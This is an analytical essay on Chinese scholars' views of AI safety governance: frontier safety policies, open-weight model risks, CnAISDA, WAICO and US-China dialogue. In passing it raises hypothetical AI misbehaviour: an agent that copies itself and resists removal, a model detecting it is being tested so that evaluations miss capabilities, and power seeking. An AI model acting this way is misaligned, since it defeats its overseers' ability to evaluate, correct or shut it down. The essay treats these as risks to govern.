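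But the history of the car is a poor guide to the danger of AI improving itself beyond anyone's control, because the rules for that would have to exist beforehand. In Xue's account, driving licences and traffic laws emerged because roads could not work with untrained drivers and constant accidents, and society learned from those accidents. Xue said in the interview that advance preparation is essential, but he did not explain how it fits with learning by doing.

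He has combined the two concerns for years. In an April 2024 speech, which Geopolitechs also translated, he complained at length about obstacles to China's AI industry, including American bans on advanced chips, poor data, impatient investors, and Chinese models that were little more than a shell around foreign ones. Later in the speech he asked whether AI might become uncontrollable and threaten the survival of human society. That spring he also listed predictable, prudent and agile governance among the industry's needs. He treats governance as one of the conditions of growth, and seldom discusses what China should do if the two conflict.

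### Errors that nobody can correct

Learning by doing works only if people survive their mistakes and can still act on what they learned. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Xue joined Bengio, Hinton and others in warning of an irreversible loss of human control. If that happened, people could no longer revise the rules.

China's response to OpenClaw shows agile governance at its best. In early 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rapidly adopted this open-source AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer by itself. China's national cybersecurity response team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data, and regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. Many people had already installed it by then, but the delay was tolerable because the likely damage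 was limited. Acting after installation would be useless against an agent that could copy itself to other computers and resist removal.

Xue does not seem to have answered this objection directly, but his work offers partial answers. In a 2024 paper, he and two colleagues sort AI risks into classes and match each class with different policy tools. In principle, regulators could use light penalties for most AI products and strict advance approval for the few that might cause irreversible harm. That year he also suggested that AI companies learn from how airlines and nuclear power stations regulate themselves. Both industries learn from accidents but also require proof of safety in advance.

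Zhang and colleagues, two of whom are at Tsinghua, offer a more developed answer. They want every frontier developer to adopt a frontier safety policy. In it, the company decides in advance which dangerous capabilities to test for, what level of each would be too risky, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. It might, for example, guard the model more closely against theft, restrict who can use it, or stop its release. The *Science* paper similarly proposes that capabilities should trigger requirements automatically, but Zhang and colleagues fit their proposal into China's existing system for emergencies.

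That system has four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Since February 2025 the national emergency plan has listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two phases, and compare this to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes. Regulators could still revise the thresholds as they learned more, so the proposal is compatible with agile governance, but companies would have to act before harm occurred.

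These policies are weakest on enforcement. In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that published the first one in 2023, removed a promise to pause development from its policy. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason for China to make the policies compulsory. Even then, regulators would depend on tests that may miss a capability, particularly if a model can detect that it is being tested.

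### Open-weight models

Open-weight models already raise the problem of irreversible errors, because nobody can recall them after release. Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio disagreed about such models on a panel in Paris in February 2025, though they used the looser term "open source", which can also cover a model's code and training data.

Fu argued that openness gives people better opportunities to find and fix problems, and that the big American companies' secrecy makes people nervous (BBC, *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*). Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. In Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Fu acknowledged that openness has risks. Later that month, in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*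 (2025), she added that openness suits a Chinese belief in developing AI for people's benefit.

Fu's argument works for ordinary software, where users who learn of a flaw install a corrected version, but it works less well for dangerous capabilities. A criminal who has downloaded a model that can help with a cyberattack has no reason to replace it with a safer one, and can often remove its safeguards. Bengio's objection is about what happens after a problem is found, so it is consistent with his concession about finding problems. Xue also supported Bengio's objection, perhaps unintentionally, when he said in 2024 that misusing AI is cheap and that preventing misuse is difficult and expensive.

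How much this matters depends on how capable the models are. The benefits of outside inspection could easily outweigh the risk of misuse for a weak model, and Chinese models were less powerful when Fu spoke. Bengio has the better argument when a model can find serious software flaws on its own.

China also has strong economic reasons to keep its models open. In July 2026 Chinese officials in Geneva promoted them as a development tool for poorer countries, according to Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026). One speaker, Yu Xiaohui, had led the launch of the companies' updated safety commitments a year earlier. In his October essay, Xue recommends large training programmes that build on the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models. He also calls for cooperation to stop people from using AI to design biological and chemical weapons, but he does not say whether some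 models might be too dangerous to release.

China's open-source policy may be changing. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer noted that Xi had reaffirmed his support for open source in July 2026, but she expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. The press also reported that Beijing might restrict exports of China's most advanced models. Laboratory leaders said they had felt no government pressure to close their models, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Any restrictions might be meant more to protect Chinese technology than to prevent misuse.

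In September, *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. A staged release could preserve much of what Fu values if developers let outside experts examine the model first and publish the weights only after fixing the problems those experts find. Developers would also have to be willing to keep the weights private when they cannot fix those problems.

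## What international arrangements do they propose, and who has taken them up?

If a Chinese company holds back a dangerous model, people in China are still exposed to dangerous models from other countries. The Tsinghua scholars therefore want governments to treat AI safety as something countries provide for one another, and have suggested several ways to organize this.

### Safety as a global public good

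At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, a group of Chinese institutions published a working report that described AI safety as a global public good. Singer and colleagues name Xue as its lead drafter. His exact role is uncertain, because *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) lists eight other people before "et al." in its citation of the report.

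Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can shut others out. A stable climate meets both conditions. Ocean fish meet only the second, since a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest.

Blomquist and colleagues, who include a scholar from Tsinghua's public policy school, explain why markets supply too little of such a good. A company that spends a year making its model safe pays the whole cost, but its rivals and people who never use the model also benefit. Each company or country is therefore tempted to let the others pay. If enough of them do, total spending on safety is too low, which is an argument for public funding and international agreements.

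The argument works better for the result, a world without AI catastrophes, than for the means of achieving it. A laboratory can keep a testing method secret, and a government may not want a rival to have safety research that also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility could place too little responsibility on the few leading developers.

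They draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who pointed out that some actors are large enough to gain from providing a public good even if nobody else contributes. The United States and China might be such actors, which would give them selfish reasons to act first, although each acting alone could also worsen the race between them.

The Shanghai report used the phrase "global public good" to cover much more than preventing catastrophes. It put safety alongside reliability and fairness, and treated knowledge about how to govern AI as something to share. Two months later, scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Venice used the phrase mainly for preventing catastrophic risks, while a UN advisory body applied it to pooled scientific knowledge. People who agree that AI safety is a global public good may therefore want quite different things.

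### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue's institute hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads. Xue introduced CnAISDA there as a collaborative network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

Its eight founding members all existed already:

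- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **Laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Think tanks close to government:** the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

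Several groups had competed in 2024 to become China's safety institute, and creating a network meant the government did not have to choose among them. Singer and colleagues found the last member listed surprising because it had done little work on AI. They suggest it might handle administration or represent industry.

Britain's institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff, and it tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. In June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues concluded its main job was to represent China abroad. The association did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Fu Ying said it had government support, but Concordia AI noted that no government representative had publicly endorsed it.

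At the launch, the organizers handed out a proposal for international cooperation. They wanted scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version, which Singer and colleagues reprint, is weaker on this point because it calls for early warning (预警) about such systems but not for thresholds like those the Venice statement proposed.

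Both versions also say the world should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating, an ambitious goal, especially for open-weight models.

It was unclear at first which foreign institutes would work with CnAISDA. The United States had put the Beijing Academy of AI on a trade blacklist, though Singapore had already worked with the academy on testing. In his October 2026 essay, Xue still complained that the international network of safety institutes was not inclusive and that India was planning a separate network for developing countries. CnAISDA gave foreigners a Chinese organization to contact, but it evidently had not brought the main institutes together.

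### Seats at the United Nations

Xue has served on the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration, which is not an AI body but advises the Economic and Social Council on how governments work. The Chinese members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI were Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, a law professor, neither of whom works at Tsinghua. Both took part in a forum described by Concordia AI (2024).

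Yoshua Bengio, whom the Tsinghua scholars know from IDAIS, co-chairs a newer body, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In its first report, the panel warned that clear evidence of a danger may come too late for governments to act, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize their evidence.

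The panel presented the report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states. The dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. This short mandate supports Xue's view that the UN is good at hearing everyone but poorly equipped to carry out decisions.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai less than two weeks after the Geneva meeting, and Xue counted eight more in his October essay. No major Western democracy was among the founders, according to the Asia Society.

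Tanner and colleagues see WAICO as part of a Chinese attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Xue told *People's Daily* that it was "a complete misconception" to think WAICO might replace the UN in some areas (Pekingnology's translation). He thinks the UN has the legitimacy and WAICO can turn the UN's ideas into action. Both may be right, since WAICO can do work that the UN has no money for and also give China more influence than it would have among the UN's 193 member states.

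China has so far promised mostly help with using AI. *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (富博, 2026), an article for the state news site China Economic Net, lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

Many governments want this. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A country may therefore have joined WAICO for the training, so its membership is poor evidence that it supports work on catastrophic risk.

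Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, described two ways Chinese experience could spread. Other governments could study China's rules and borrow what suits them, or countries could write joint rules for problems none can handle alone. Borrowing could work well for rules such as labeling AI-generated images, but it would do little about loss of control over AI, because a country that copies good rules is not protected from a laboratory in a country that hasn't.

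### Xue's plan of October 2026

Xue's essay of 8 October is his fullest account of what should happen next. He finds four faults in the present system:

- **Too many weak forums.** The UN lacks the means to carry out decisions, the AI summits cannot bind anyone, and companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public.
- **Rivalry between great powers.** Leading countries treat governance as part of technological competition.
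- **The AI divide.** A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data, models and talent.
- **Safety work that lags behind the risks.** Countries test models in different ways and do not accept one another's results.

He proposes to divide the work. The UN would concentrate on tasks such as capacity building, where it matters that every country has a voice. The international standards organization and national research institutes would handle technical standards and the recognition of safety tests. The great powers would discuss the most sensitive subjects among themselves or in small groups.

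Xue sees that this could produce more disconnected forums, so he calls for "interface rules" (接口规则) to link the levels. He asks how the UN would come to recognize a technical body's testing standard, and how a deal between great powers would become a rule for everyone. These are the right questions, but he does not answer them. If the United States and China agreed on a test for models that can help design a pathogen, other countries would still have to decide whether to accept a standard they had no part in writing, and someone would need access to the models to check the results.

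He wants WAICO's first special working groups to deal with three dangers: people using AI to design and make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; AI attacks on critical infrastructure; and loss of control. He also wants WAICO to develop a technical framework for recognizing safety tests across borders, which he considers less politically sensitive than most other subjects. This work would take WAICO well beyond training and weather warnings. But most of its members do not develop frontier models, and the American companies that do are outside it. A working group on loss of control would have to involve those companies.

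A reader who distrusts the Chinese government could accept most of these passages on safety, but other parts of the essay argue for China's position. Xue writes that China is providing safety governance just as others are cutting back, and that this timing is key to why its plan has been widely recognized. He criticizes the safety institutes' network for being exclusive but doesn't mention that Western democracies are absent from WAICO.

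Xue makes both kinds of argument about the AI divide. He warns that poorer countries could fall permanently behind, and that models trained mostly on English may come to define other people's cultures for them. These concerns are serious, and he held them before WAICO existed. In July 2024 he told the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets under the UN's development goals, while harming progress on a few. But in the October essay he says that Chinese aid projects will build support for China's ideas on governance, and that people should not underestimate the projects' strategic value.

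Xue accuses American technology giants of investing in developing countries to lock them into American technology. Chinese companies have commercial interests there too, and Xue told *People's Daily* that they would find new business by helping these countries adopt AI. Open models make it easier for a country to change suppliers, though it may still depend on a foreign company for chips, data centres and maintenance. China is also on the richer side of the divide. According to the UN panel, it has about 15 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, while the United States has about 75 percent.

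### Working with the United States

Xue wants China and the United States to cooperate on safety even while they compete. They began to do so under President Biden, when officials held one round of talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons (AI Safety in China). Between those two events, Xue appeared at a forum in Shanghai with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Both acknowledged that the governments might have expected different things from the talks and thought it useful for experts to meet outside official channels (Concordia AI).

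Speaking to Americans on Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026, Xue objected to the idea of an AI race between the United States and China. He said the real race was a global one to build the best model that was also safe and reliable, and that an unexpected innovation from elsewhere could change who was ahead. He proposed that the two countries look for "safe zones", areas where cooperation served both, and named two. The first was safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." He said scientists could develop standards, technology and protocols together. The second was helping poorer countries gain access to AI.

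The *Washington Post*'s editorial board called Sanders's approach a dangerous "fantasy" and wrote that the two Chinese academics had argued for bringing in the UN to create guardrails. That describes Xue's remarks poorly. According to Pekingnology's transcript, he mentioned UN efforts mainly as examples of work that was fragmented and not effective enough, and his own proposals were about cooperation among scientists.

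Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. He was arguing about who should be in charge and did not answer Xue's main point. An American standard would not make a Chinese laboratory safer unless China adopted it. A stronger objection would have been that joint safety research could help China build more capable models. The two sides could reduce that risk by starting with tests and warnings and leaving out their training methods.

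Xiao Qian made a similar proposal in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), which CISS published on 14 May during Trump's visit to Beijing. She called for better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and confidence-building steps in military AI and cyber stability. Her main reason is that a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack. If an AI agent from one country disrupted the other's power grid, officials would need a quick way to find out whether it was deliberate.

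After that visit, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails." Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, welcomed this in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026) and proposed a joint committee of officials and experts to write tests for dangerous behaviour such as power seeking. Xue was less hopeful, telling *People's Daily* in July that there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States on global governance for the time being.

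By the time he wrote the October essay, he expected the first round of official talks to prioritize a system for the two sides to notify each other about frontier model risks. He thought such a system was technical enough to avoid political trouble and would help build basic trust. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

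An incident channel is for use after something has gone wrong. Under Xue's system, a government could also pass on a warning when tests showed that a new model was dangerous, before anyone had misused it. The September channel is closer to what Xiao asked for in May.

Although the essay appeared in October, Xue probably wrote it before the September announcement. He traces the official dialogue back to the May summit, treats its first round as still to come, and says that the two presidents are about to meet. He also refers to recent discussions at the UN General Assembly, which suggests that he finished the essay in the second half of September, shortly before the leaders met. He could have meant their November meeting in Shenzhen, but then he is unlikely to have left out what they had agreed in September.

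Even the earlier date does not show that officials took up Xue's idea. He writes that the notification system looks likely to be on the agenda, which suggests he had heard about the plan or guessed it, so officials may have thought of it first.

The November meeting produced less detail. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while according to the Chinese account, AI should always stay under human control. Bessent, who had dismissed cooperation in the spring, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that neither government put that in a written statement. Xue's practical proposals for shared tests and early warnings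 go further than these principles.

### Does Beijing listen to them?

The best evidence for the scholars' influence on Chinese policy comes from Singer and colleagues, who think the people behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leadership's thinking. In April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

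They may have, but the timing is weak evidence, because officials used similar language before the association existed. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that uncontrolled competition over AI was a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the UN said that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI.

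This idea is common, so the ambassador's staff might have taken it from the 2021 norms of Xue's expert committee or from many other sources.

Xue sometimes clearly takes his wording from China's leaders. In his July 2026 speech, Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Xue repeats this list almost exactly in his October essay, presenting it as China's established position.

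The case for influence is much stronger for the creation of CnAISDA, because Singer and colleagues used their interviews to trace how it came about. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in November 2023, and some of China's leading AI experts began to want one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark's comments prompted a discussion of the idea, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Eight months later they had CnAISDA, with at least some official support.

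Singer and colleagues were unsure whether its founders could turn that success into domestic policy, and suggested the Shanghai conference of July 2025 as an early test. At the conference, the government proposed WAICO and Chinese companies updated their voluntary safety commitments. Neither step required Chinese developers to test their models for catastrophic risks.
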